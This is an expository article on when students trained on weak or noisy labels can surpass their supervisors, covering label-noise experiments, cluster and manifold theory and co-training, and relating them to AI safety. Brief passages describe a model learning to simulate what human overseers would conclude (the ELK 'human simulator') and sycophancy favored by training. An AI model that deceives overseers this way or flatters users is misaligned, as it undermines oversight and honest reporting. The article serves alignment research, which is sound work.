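# When unlabeled data lets a learner surpass its supervisor, and whether values meet the conditions

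## The question: how a learner could do better than its labels

Most classifiers in machine learning learn from labels. People, or an older program, mark each example with an answer, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs agree with those answers. Labels are expensive and often wrong, but unlabeled examples are cheap. A chat service, for instance, may hold millions of messages and could never pay people to read them all. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labels with many unlabeled examples, and weak supervision trains on labels of doubtful quality. Research in both fields has found that, surprisingly, a model trained on faulty labels can become more accurate than the person or program that supplied them.

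Whether a learner does better than its labels depends on structure in the examples themselves. For AI safety, the open question is whether honesty and harmlessness have this kind of structure.

### A tired rater

Suppose the chat service pays a rater to sort messages into harmful and harmless, and the rater, tired after nine hundred messages, gets some of them wrong. The rater is the *supervisor*. A supervisor can also be a written rule, such as a list of forbidden words, or a small and weak model. Each of the rater's answers is a *weak label*, meaning one that may be wrong. The service trains a classifier, the *student*, on these labels.

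Suppose a panel of specialists spends a day on two hundred of the messages, argues over each one and settles on answers that everybody has good reason to accept. These answers are the *trusted labels*. All the other messages count as *unlabeled data*, whether or not the tired rater has seen them, and so does the text a language model learns from in pretraining, its initial training. The student has surpassed its supervisor if its answers match the trusted labels more often than the rater's do on messages held back for testing.

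### Saving labels and correcting them

People credit unlabeled data with two different benefits, which are easy to confuse. The first is that a learner with a good estimate of how messages are distributed may need far fewer correct labels to reach a given accuracy. Much of the theory of semi-supervised learning is about this benefit. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020), for example, surveys results that compare how many labels a learner needs with and without unlabeled examples. The learner doesn't surpass its supervisor in this case, because the labels are correct.

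The other benefit is correction, which means the student gives the right answer on examples where the supervisor gave the wrong one. Only correction counts as surpassing the supervisor, and a method that saves labels may not correct any. For example, a method might sort messages into groups of similar ones and apply one label to each whole group. This works with very few labels if they are correct, but if a group's label is wrong, the method gets the whole group wrong.

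### Random errors cancel

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) demonstrated correction cleanly in *Who Said What*. They trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known answers, varying how many of the training labels were wrong. With every label right, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits. When the researchers changed each label to one of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.5, the error rose only to 2.29%. At probability 0.8, the supervisor was wrong four times out of five, but the network still misread just 8.23%.

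When each label is wrong with probability 0.8, a fifth of the images of a 4 are still labeled 4, while each of the other nine digits is the label on just under 9% of them. So 4 remains the most common label among images that look like a 4. This works only if the student treats those images as alike, which is a modest requirement on the structure of the inputs.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, pushed the idea much further. They added 100 randomly labeled digits for every correctly labeled one, so that about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 by chance, and still got test accuracy above 90%. They also biased the wrong labels toward particular digits, and the result held as long as the right label remained at least slightly more likely than any other. Noisier labels required more data. With 10 noisy labels per clean one,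 a network needed about 2,000 clean examples to reach 90%, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their result. Their wrong labels could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on what the particular image looked like. Guan and colleagues say their own result similarly requires the teacher's errors to be random.

### Systematic errors do not

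If drowsiness makes the rater mislabel 20 of every 100 messages at random, nothing about a message predicts whether its label is wrong. A student that has learned the real difference between harmful and harmless messages will agree with 80% of the rater's labels, and no rule that carries over to new messages can agree with more of them.

Suppose the rater is alert instead of drowsy, but marks every message containing a swear word as harmful and everything else as harmless, and is also wrong 20 times in 100. A student that has learned the real difference again agrees with 80% of the labels, but one that has learned "contains a swear word" agrees with all of them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it now pushes the student toward the mistake, and more labels strengthen that push. This is a *systematic error*, a mistake the supervisor makes on a whole kind of example. It is the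 hard case because the mistaken rule is a consistent function of the message, and a student that can learn what harm is can usually learn what swearing is too.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study in which small language models label data for larger ones, compared the two kinds of error at equal label accuracy. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations on a set of science questions. The weak supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the numbers in each record, while the student received all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly. The student largely did so, barely improving on the supervisor and matching its labels more often than those labels were right. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was far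 more accurate than its labels.

In the most telling variant, the researchers added random noise to the restricted supervisor's labels. The student filtered out the noise and kept the supervisor's rule, so its accuracy recovered to roughly the supervisor's own but went no higher.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and passing circumstances. A rater who accepts "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" in one session and rejects it in the next has made a passing error, while a rater without medical knowledge who rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures will reject it every time. Chew and colleagues count fatigue among the passing circumstances, but its effects may not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026),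 a hypothesis paper without data of its own, points out that the effects of a rater's changing states cancel only if they scatter around a stable judgment. If long shifts make raters skim long messages and approve them, hiring more raters on the same shifts will not remove the error.

Real labels for harm contain errors of this kind. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets that paid raters had marked as hateful, offensive or neither. The "offensive" label correlated with African American English (0.42). A classifier trained on the ratings extended this association to tweets that the raters had *not* marked offensive, flagging as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues assume that neither dialect is more toxic on average, and without that assumption the labels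 might be right. But when they told raters the likely dialect of a tweet in an experiment, the average rating for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the original label evidently came from raters not knowing the dialect.

The pattern is not always so uniform. *Reward models* learn from comparisons of answers to score how good an answer is, and *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that their preference between dialects reverses depending on the topic. A student can still learn an error like that because it is predictable from the text, and it is probably harder to notice.

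A learner won't necessarily copy its supervisor's mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, as others in the field do, that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, so if pretraining has already given a model the intended concept, that concept may be a simpler fit to the labels than the supervisor's confused version of it. They name sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a case where simplicity favors the wrong rule. "Agree" is very simple, and it accounts for a lot of human approval.

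### The basic limit

Two worlds could contain the same messages with the same labels but differ in what makes a message harmful. In one, it is swearing, and the wide-awake rater is always right. In the other, it is something else, and the rater is wrong a fifth of the time. The student receives the same data in both worlds, so a given training procedure produces the same rule, which can't be right in both. Adding a billion messages wouldn't help if they also looked the same in both worlds.

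Mey and Loog describe a version of this limit that goes back to work by Seeger in 2000. If the distribution of the inputs and the rule that labels them arise independently, no amount of unlabeled input changes a rational learner's beliefs about the rule. The inputs can still help, because a learner that knows which messages are common can take more care over those. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) makes the same point. This may reduce the number of labels the learner needs, but it gives the learner no reason to favor the true rule over the supervisor's.

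Something therefore has to tie the distribution of inputs to the correct labels. If harmful and harmless messages form two separate clumps, with swearing scattered through both, a learner can find the gap between the clumps without any labels, and the swear-word rule splits each clump. Researchers formalize such links by assuming, for instance, that classes form clusters or vary slowly along a surface. Mey and Loog warn that when such an assumption is false, unlabeled data can make a learner worse. The clumps may also follow the supervisor's bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) starts from the observation that weak supervisors and unlabeled data often both have systematic biases.

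The direction of cause and effect is one clue to whether a bet is reasonable. Mey and Loog summarize an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that inputs carry information about the labeling when the label causes the input, as an illness causes symptoms, but carry none when the input causes the label. For harm, the direction depends on the definition. If "harmful" means that the writer intended a threat, the intention shaped the words, which is the favorable direction. If it means that a reader would be hurt, the words cause the harm, which is the unfavorable direction.

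### What this has to do with values

Developers steer language models largely by having people rate outputs and training the models to produce what those people rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. The ratings are then weak labels, and there are no trusted labels to check them against. Their errors are unlikely to be random, because people miss problems that are hard to see.

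*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond, people judge from camera footage whether the diamond is safe, and a student learns from their judgments to answer questions. The student might become a "direct translator", which reports what the AI's internal model of the room contains, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces them. If the labels contain no mistakes, both fit them equally well and give different answers only later, when the footage is misleading. The simulator is a larger-scale version of the swear-word rule, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has plenty of material from which to learn it.

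*Honesty*, as Burns and colleagues use the word, means that a model reports what it believes to be true. Truthfulness means that the report is true, so a model with a false belief can be honest and wrong. Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so experiments mostly use statements with known answers, preferably ones the model can be expected to know, and test whether something inside the model separates the true statements from the false ones. Success shows that the truth is available for the model to report, but honesty also requires the model to report what it believes.

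*Harmlessness* is harder to define, but it can be taken to mean that a model does not produce content or give help that is likely to injure people. Experiments usually reduce this to labeling a request or an answer as harmful or not. A factual statement can often be checked against the world, but the trusted label for harm is itself a human judgment, though a more careful one, and raters' convictions affect it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Where careful people continue to disagree, there may be no trusted label for judging whether a learner has surpassed its supervisor.

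### Looking inside the student

Whether a model's inputs are organized by truth or by harm depends on how the model encodes them. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The list for each input is its *representation*, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests lie mostly on one side of that space and harmless ones on the other, a simple classifier called a *linear probe* can separate them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The list of weights is a *direction* in the space, and the total measures how far along that direction an input lies.

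Linear probes miss information that a model encodes in more complex ways. When Burns and colleagues trained on correct labels, linear probes averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks, while retraining the whole model reached 82%. An accurate probe trained on trusted labels shows that the model encodes a distinction, but not whether a student with only weak labels would find it.

Probes are usually scored by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe detects a real difference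 but ranks the requests backwards, which can happen when a direction learned on one kind of text is applied to another.

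## Classes that form clusters or lie on a surface

The oldest theorems about unlabeled data assume that classes form clusters, as harmful and harmless messages might. A learner that has found the clusters needs labels only to tell which is which. The theorems assume the labels are right, but a small extension shows when a learner can also correct wrong ones.

### A mixture with two parts

Castelli and Cover analyzed an idealized version of this problem in 1995. Suppose some measurement turns each message into a number $x$. A share $\pi$ of the messages is harmful, with density $f_1(x)$, and the rest are harmless, with density $f_0(x)$. The values of $x$ for unlabeled messages then follow the mixture $\pi f_1(x) + (1-\pi) f_0(x)$. Statisticians call a mixture *identifiable* if only one set of components and weights could have produced it. A learner with unlimited unlabeled data can recover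 both components of an identifiable mixture, but it can't tell which one is harmful.

That leaves two hypotheses, the right naming and the swapped one, and each labeled message is evidence for one or the other. Under the right naming, the density of a message at $x$ with the label "harmful" is $\pi f_1(x)$. Under the swapped naming it is $(1-\pi) f_0(x)$. The learner multiplies these values over its $n$ labeled messages and keeps the naming with the larger product. The chance of picking the wrong one shrinks roughly as $B^n$, where

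$$B = 2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\int \sqrt{f_1(x)\,f_0(x)}\;dx .$$

$B$ measures how much the two components overlap. It is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical and equally common. When $B$ is below 1, the *excess* error, the part above that of the best possible classifier, falls exponentially in the number of labels. For two equally common bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers 2 apart, $B$ is about 0.61, so ten labels bring the risk of swapped names to about 0.7% and twenty to less than 0.005%. Because the curves overlap, even the best threshold misclassifies about 16% of the messages, and extra labels don't change that.

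This strong result requires strong assumptions: the learner knows the mixture exactly, there are only two classes, and each component matches one class. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) relaxes all three. With $K$ classes, the learner has to match $K$ regions to $K$ names, which is at least as hard as the coupon collector's problem of drawing at random until every type has appeared. If ten equally common regions don't overlap, a learner drawing messages at random needs about 29 labels on average before it has one from each. In general the number grows as $K \log K$. Dan and colleagues proved that on the order of $K \log K$ labels are also enough when the regions overlap and only approximate the true classes, provided that the right label is clearly the most common one in each region.

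### Clusters as connected dense regions

Real data rarely come with a known formula for each class, and the *cluster assumption* doesn't require one. Seeger stated it informally: two points should share a label if a path between them stays within regions of relatively high density. Rigollet made this precise in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, which keeps only the points where the input density $p(x)$ is at least a chosen level $\lambda$. The clusters are the connected regions that remain. The assumption is that the same label is the more likely one at every point in a cluster, though individual labels can still be noisy.

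Lowering the density threshold $\lambda$ merges clusters, which makes the assumption stronger because larger regions must share a label. Raising it leaves more of the data outside the clusters, where the assumption doesn't apply. Rigollet therefore measures error only within the clusters.

His classifier takes a majority vote on each island. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a point at $x$ has the label 1, and for island $T_j$ define

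$$\delta_j = \int_{T_j} |2\eta(x)-1|\,p(x)\,dx ,$$

which combines how much of the data the island holds with how lopsided its labels are. If the learner knows the islands, its expected excess error on them after $n$ labels is at most $2\sum_j \delta_j e^{-n\delta_j^2/2}$. Take two islands that each hold half of the data, with labels that split 90 to 10. Then $\delta_j$ is 0.4 for both, and the bound is about 3% at 50 labels and 0.05% at 100.

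A learner that doesn't know the islands has to estimate them from unlabeled data, which requires that the islands have no vanishingly thin parts and that some minimum gap separates them. Mey and Loog point out that the error added by this estimation falls only polynomially with the number of unlabeled examples, so keeping the exponential rate takes exponentially more unlabeled examples than labeled ones.

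### Majority votes on wrong labels

These theorems assume that labels come from the true distribution, so the more common label on an island is correct by definition. When a supervisor makes systematic errors, the more common label may be wrong. The following extension to weak labels is not in the papers above, but it needs only arithmetic.

Suppose every cluster has a single true label. Cluster $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the data, and the supervisor is right on a share $a_k$ of it. The supervisor's accuracy is $\sum_k w_k a_k$. A student that takes the majority of many weak labels in each cluster gets the whole cluster right if $a_k$ is above one half and the whole cluster wrong if it is below. So the student's advantage over its supervisor is

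$$\sum_{a_k > 1/2} w_k(1-a_k)\;-\sum_{a_k < 1/2} w_k a_k .$$

The first sum counts the mistakes that the vote repairs, and the second counts the correct labels that it overrules. With ten clusters of equal size, supervisors of nearly the same accuracy can have very different students:

| Supervisor's accuracy by cluster | Supervisor overall | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clusters at 85%, one at 35% | 80% | 90% |
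| Eight clusters at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Six clusters at 100%, four at 45% | 78% | 60% |

In the first row, the supervisor makes scattered mistakes in nine clusters. The vote corrects all of them but gets the entire tenth cluster wrong. In the second row, the vote changes nothing, because the supervisor labels each cluster either all right or all wrong. In the third, the supervisor is slightly worse than a coin flip on four clusters, so the student gets every example in those clusters wrong.

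More weak labels make the third case worse. In a cluster where each label has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 11 labels is still right about 37% of the time, but the majority of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. The vote still converges at Rigollet's exponential rate, but now to the supervisor's mistake.

A systematic error can still disappear in such a vote if the mistakes are a minority in every cluster. For example, a rater might mark every message with a swear word as harmful. If friendly swearing is scattered through a large cluster of harmless chat and makes up a tenth of it, the correct labels on the other nine tenths outvote the rater's mistakes. But if friendly swearing forms its own cluster, perhaps because gamers write that way, the rater mislabels the entire cluster and the student copies the error.

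That depends on how finely the learner divides the data. Suppose that each of the ten clusters in the first row consists of two smaller ones, one where the supervisor is always right and one where it is always wrong. A student that takes a majority vote within each of the ten clusters scores 90%, but one that votes within each of the twenty smaller clusters reproduces every weak label and scores 80%. Voting in coarser clusters corrects more errors, but only as long as each cluster has one true label. In a cluster where 10% of the messages are exceptions, a majority vote can get at most 90% right, even if the supervisor got 95%.

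Clusters may also reflect a property other than the one being labeled. If tweets clustered by dialect rather than by offensiveness, a vote on raters' labels in each cluster would mark either all of a dialect's tweets as offensive or none of them.

A few trusted labels can show which clusters the tired rater mostly gets wrong. The panel of specialists settled two hundred messages, which would put about twenty in each of ten equal clusters, far more than needed to find such a cluster. If every message in a cluster truly has the same label, one trusted label per cluster is enough. But the weak labels then contribute very little, because the correction comes from the specialists and the clusters save them time.

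### A gap that only the unlabeled data show

Theorists once disagreed about how much clusters help. Some proved exponential gains, while others, including Rigollet, found no improvement in the learning rate for a fixed collection of distributions. Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data*, attributed the conflict to the width of the gap between clusters.

If $n$ points fill a unit cube in $d$ dimensions, the typical spacing between neighbors is about $n^{-1/d}$. In three dimensions, the spacing is about 0.1 with 1,000 labeled examples and about 0.01 with a million unlabeled ones. Ignoring constants, a gap 0.3 wide is visible in the labeled examples alone, so the unlabeled ones add nothing. A gap of 0.003 is too narrow to see in either sample. A gap of 0.03 is visible in the unlabeled examples but not in the labeled ones, so a semi-supervised learner can do better than any learner that uses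 only labeled examples.

Singh and colleagues propose a learner that treats two points as connected if a chain of closely spaced unlabeled points runs between them and the density changes smoothly along the chain. It then fits a smooth function to the labels within each connected region. When the gap lies in the useful range, its error for numerical labels falls as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how smooth the target is within a cluster. The worst-case error of a learner with labels alone falls no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. With $d = 3$, $\alpha = 2$ and a thousand labels, the two expressions are about 0.02 and 0.1, again ignoring constants.

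Overlapping clusters can also help. Where two clusters overlap, their densities add up, so the density jumps at the edge of the overlap. With enough unlabeled data, a learner can find that edge. If the overlap is wide, the semi-supervised learner keeps its faster rate no matter how many labels the supervised learner gets.

To get the faster rates in the useful range, the analysis assumes far more than $n^{2d}$ unlabeled examples, which for a thousand labels in three dimensions means far more than $10^{18}$. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* also points out that any fixed gap between separate clusters eventually becomes visible in the labeled data. For unlabeled data to keep its advantage as the samples grow, the gap has to shrink, so the learners face a different set of tasks at each sample size. This weakens claims about rates, but it matters less to a chat service with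 a budget for two hundred trusted labels.

More importantly, weak labels are usually plentiful. If the tired rater labels every message, the labeled sample is as large as the unlabeled one and shows the same gaps between clusters. The student can still correct the rater's errors by not drawing a boundary through a cluster, but the unlabeled data no longer show the clusters more clearly than the labeled data do.

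High dimension is the more serious problem. In a thousand dimensions, the typical spacing by this estimate is 0.993 for a thousand labeled points and still 0.979 for a billion unlabeled ones. The range of gaps between clusters that the unlabeled points could reveal and the labeled points could not is therefore very narrow. Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, so clusters are of little use for this purpose unless the data occupy a much smaller part of the space.

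### Surfaces

Examples of a class often lie near a curve or surface, which mathematicians call a *manifold*. A photograph of a cup may have a million pixels, but photographs taken while walking once around the cup differ mainly in the camera's angle, so they lie near a closed curve in a million-dimensional space. Two photographs may be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, and a learner can discover this only by seeing the photographs in between.

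Mey and Loog warn that people use "manifold assumption" for two different claims. One is only that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. The other is that the label changes slowly along that surface. The second claim ties the inputs to the labels, and most of the benefit comes from it.

Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, turned the assumption into a training method. The learner joins each example to its near neighbors, labeled or not, and gives each pair a weight $W_{ij}$ that is larger for closer pairs and zero for pairs it doesn't join. The resulting network stands in for the unknown surface. If $f(x_i)$ is the student's score for example $i$, the penalty for changing quickly along the surface is

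$$\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,\bigl(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\bigr)^2 = \mathbf{f}^{\top} L\,\mathbf{f}, \qquad L = D - W .$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of all the scores, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each example's links. The matrix $L$ is the *graph Laplacian*. With $n$ labeled and $m$ unlabeled examples, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) + c_1\|f\|^2 + \frac{c_2}{(n+m)^2}\,\mathbf{f}^{\top} L\,\mathbf{f} .$$

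The first term measures how badly the scores fit the labels, the second penalizes complicated functions, and the third penalizes scores that differ between neighbors. Only the third involves unlabeled examples. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

A toy case shows how the third term can correct a label. One message has the weak label 1 (harmful), and each of its four neighbors has the label 0. Suppose the objective has no complexity term, measures fit by squared error, and gives each link the same weight as each label. The best scores are then 1/3 for the central message and 1/6 for each neighbor, so with a cutoff at one half, the student overrules the "harmful" label. This corrects an error if the neighbors' labels are right. But if the rater caught one disguised threat and missed the four near-copies around it, the scores are the same and the student discards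 the only correct label. The penalty is a softer form of the majority vote and has the same weakness. *Expansion*, a later condition, also works through neighbors, but requires that enough of them have correct labels.

Niyogi gave a clear example of how much knowing the surface can help. The inputs lie on a loop in the plane, possibly a very contorted one, with one half labeled +1 and the other −1. A learner that knows the loop only needs to find the two points where the label changes, which is easy. No finite set of labeled points is enough for a learner that doesn't know the loop, because many different loops pass through all the positive points on one half and all the negative points on the other, and these loops would give the next point different labels.

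Theorists describe this difference by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the known loop and infinite for the unknown one. The result depends on allowing arbitrarily contorted loops. Mey and Loog observe that if all the loops had to be reasonably smooth, a finite number of labeled points would trace them well enough and the advantage would disappear.

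In 2007, Lafferty and Wasserman studied the case where labels are numbers and concluded that knowing the surface does not improve the learning rate if the learner knows nothing about how the labels behave on it. Bickel and Li had already shown that an ordinary supervised method adapts to a hidden surface, learning as fast as if it worked directly in the lower dimension. Lafferty and Wasserman did find faster rates when they also assumed that the label varies smoothly where the data are dense. Their result differs from Niyogi's because his supervised learner faced an impossible task, while theirs faced targets smooth enough to learn without knowing the surface.

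Even if a model's representations of messages lie near a low-dimensional surface that captures topic and tone very well, harmful and harmless messages may be side by side all over it, so having such a surface isn't enough for values.

Azizyan and colleagues showed in 2013 how a learner could test the assumption. Their method, which Mey and Loog describe in detail, measures the distance between two points along paths and counts stretches through dense regions as shorter. A parameter sets how much shorter, with zero giving the ordinary straight-line distance. The learner tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts a held-out set of labeled examples. Because zero is among the values, the learner can always fall back on ignoring the unlabeled data, with only about $\ln(n)/n$ of added error. This safeguard fails with weak labels because the held-out labels also contain the supervisor's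 mistakes, so the learner would pick the distance that best reproduces the supervisor's labels. Even a small set of trusted labels is therefore worth reserving for this step.

### How little comes without assumptions

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, argued that unlabeled data helps very little if the learner assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution and asked how many fewer labels it would then need in the worst case.

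In their simplest problem, messages lie on a line, and those below an unknown threshold have one label while those above it have the other. A supervised learner can place its threshold at the last example on the lower side. A learner that knows the distribution of messages can do better by placing the threshold so that half of the messages whose labels are still uncertain fall on each side. To get the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the supervised learner needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels, and the other needs about half as many. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, the supervised learner needs at most 300 labels.

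No shape of the input distribution improves on that factor of two. The line can be stretched until the messages are evenly spread, and a threshold is still a threshold afterward, so the problem is exactly as hard as before. A distribution with two clear clumps is therefore no more helpful than a flat one, unless the learner also assumes that the threshold lies outside the clumps. Ben-David and colleagues proved similar limits for unions of intervals and for noisy labels. They conjectured that, for any family of rules, knowing the distribution saves at most a constant factor.

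They also found only a modest gain under Rigollet's cluster assumption, with a saving of at most a factor of $d$, the dimension of the space. This is consistent with the exponential rate, which requires each cluster to have a clear majority label. Their worst case includes clusters whose labels are split almost evenly, where any learner needs many labels to find the majority.

Later work confirmed part of the conjecture and refuted the rest. Darnstaedt, Simon and Szorenyi (2013) showed that it nearly holds when the VC dimension is finite and labels follow one of the rules exactly. If the supervised learner is allowed twice the error, it needs more labels than a learner with unlabeled data by at most a factor that depends on the VC dimension and, weakly, on the target accuracy. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*,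 studied rules where the label equals one of many yes-or-no features of the input. For these rules, the supervised learner needs more labels by a factor that grows in proportion to the VC dimension, so the factor can exceed any fixed number.

The conjecture fails completely when the VC dimension is infinite. In the counterexample from Darnstaedt and colleagues, each input is a list of any number of yes-or-no features, and each rule copies one feature. Most features are almost always "no", but the learner doesn't know in advance which ones. Once unlabeled data show which features are rarely "yes", the learner can drop the rules that copy them, because always answering "no" is nearly as accurate. It then needs only a limited number of labels to choose among the remaining rules. Without unlabeled data, no fixed number of labels is enough for every distribution in the family.

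*When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* gives a short argument that a realistic supply of unlabeled data cannot make a problem learnable if it is impossible to learn from labeled data alone. Suppose a semi-supervised learner succeeds with $n$ labeled examples and $u$ unlabeled ones, where $u$ is a fixed function of $n$. A supervised learner given $n+u$ labeled examples can erase $u$ of the labels and use the same method, so it succeeds too. The argument does not cover the examples of Niyogi and of Darnstaedt and colleagues, because the amount of unlabeled data they need has no limit that holds for the whole family of distributions.

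### When the model is wrong

A false assumption can make a learner perform worse. Many methods look for a boundary where the data are sparse, assuming that sparse regions separate the classes. This is one example of *compatibility*, a label-free score of how well a rule fits the inputs. Ben-David and colleagues gave simple cases where it misleads, even though each class forms a single hump. Two equally common bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers 2 apart merge into one hump, and the best boundary runs through its densest point, so a learner that avoids dense regions will miss it. At the start of this section, a learner that knew the two components needed about ten labels for this same mixture, so the difference comes from what each learner assumes about the inputs.

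In another case, the curves have centers 0 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The sparsest point between them lies too close to the wider curve. Ben-David and colleagues report an error of about 0.21 there, compared with 0.17 at the best threshold. These figures match the sum of the two classes' error rates. As a share of all examples, the errors are about 10.7% and 8.5%. They also construct a case where the sparsest boundary doubles the error. Given enough labels, a plain supervised learner would approach the best threshold in all of these cases.

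Cozman and Cohen explained how the damage can grow with the amount of unlabeled data. Consider a learner that fits a mixture model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make all of its data most probable. If a fraction $r$ of the examples have labels, then with a large sample it maximizes

$$r\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)\bigr] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(x\mid\theta)\bigr] ,$$

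where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first part rewards a good account of inputs and labels together, and the second rewards a good account of the inputs alone. If the model family contains the truth and the mixture is identifiable, the same parameters are best for both, and unlabeled data help. If the family is wrong, the two parts can favor different parameters. As unlabeled examples pile up, $r$ approaches zero and the learner ends up with the parameters that describe the inputs best, however badly they classify.

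Suppose half of the chat service's messages are in English and half in Spanish, and 30% in each language are harmful. A two-part mixture fitted to the unlabeled messages will probably separate the languages, since language affects nearly every word. Treating either part as the harmful class would misclassify about half of all messages. A majority vote in each part would label everything harmless, which gives 70% accuracy but misses every harmful message. Another million unlabeled messages would only make the boundary between English and Spanish more precise.

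## Web pages described in two ways: co-training and compatibility

When clusters follow the wrong property, a second description of the same examples can sometimes reveal the right one. A web page, for example, can be described by its own words or by the words in the links that point to it, which somebody else usually wrote. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used these two descriptions, or *views*, to train two classifiers that label pages for each other.

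### Course pages at four universities

Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of Cornell and the universities of Washington, Wisconsin and Texas. People had labeled every page by hand, and 22% were course home pages. Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the learner labels for only 12 of the others, three course home pages and nine other pages. The learner received the remaining 776 without labels. One classifier used only the words on a page, and the other used only the words in links to it. Both were naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word separately.

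*Co-training* then ran as follows:

1. Draw 75 unlabeled pages at random into a pool.
2. Train both classifiers on the labeled pages.
3. Let each classifier label four pages from the pool: the one it most confidently rates a course page and the three it most confidently rates something else.
4. Add these pages, with their new labels, to the labeled set, and refill the pool at random.
5. Go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in all.

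The labeled set thus grew from 12 pages to about 250, and nobody checked the new labels. These were the average error rates on the test pages over five random splits of the data:

| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" gives an error rate of 22%. Co-training cut the combined classifier's mistakes from about 29 test pages to about 13. The link classifier hardly improved, perhaps because links contain so few words, but the page classifier's error fell by half even though it was trained partly on the link classifier's labels.

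Blum and Mitchell used one small data set with one target, and they say further experiments are needed to find out what caused the improvement. They don't report how many of the added labels were wrong. Each classifier labeled only the pages it was surest of, so those labels may have been much more accurate than its 12% error suggests.

### How a systematic error becomes random

Their theorem covers a much worse starting point, where the learner has no labels, only a "weakly useful" rule on one view. Such a rule marks a reasonable share of the pages, and course pages are more common among the marked pages than among pages in general. Blum and Mitchell's example is a rule that marks pages containing the word "handouts". The theorem assumes that each view is enough to determine the label and that the views are *conditionally independent* given the label. This means that once you know whether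 a page is a course page, knowing its words doesn't help you predict the words in its links.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages are course pages, and that "handouts" appears on 60 of them and on 40 other pages. A supervisor that marks every page containing "handouts" as a course page is wrong on 180 pages, because it misses 140 course pages and marks 40 other pages by mistake. This is only slightly better than marking nothing, which is wrong on 200. The errors are also systematic, since the rule misses every course page without the word, and a student that reads the pages could copy the rule exactly.

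A student that sees only the links is in a different position. Suppose there are four kinds of link:

| Words in the links | Pages | Course page? | Marked if the views are independent | Marked if the views share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A course number | 120 | Yes | 36 (30%) | 60 (50%) |
| "Seminar" | 80 | Yes | 24 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| A person's name | 700 | No | 35 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| "Workshop" | 100 | No | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) |

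If the views are independent, "handouts" appears on 30% of course pages and 5% of other pages, regardless of their links. The links then don't predict which course pages the supervisor missed, so the supervisor's systematic error is random noise for this student.

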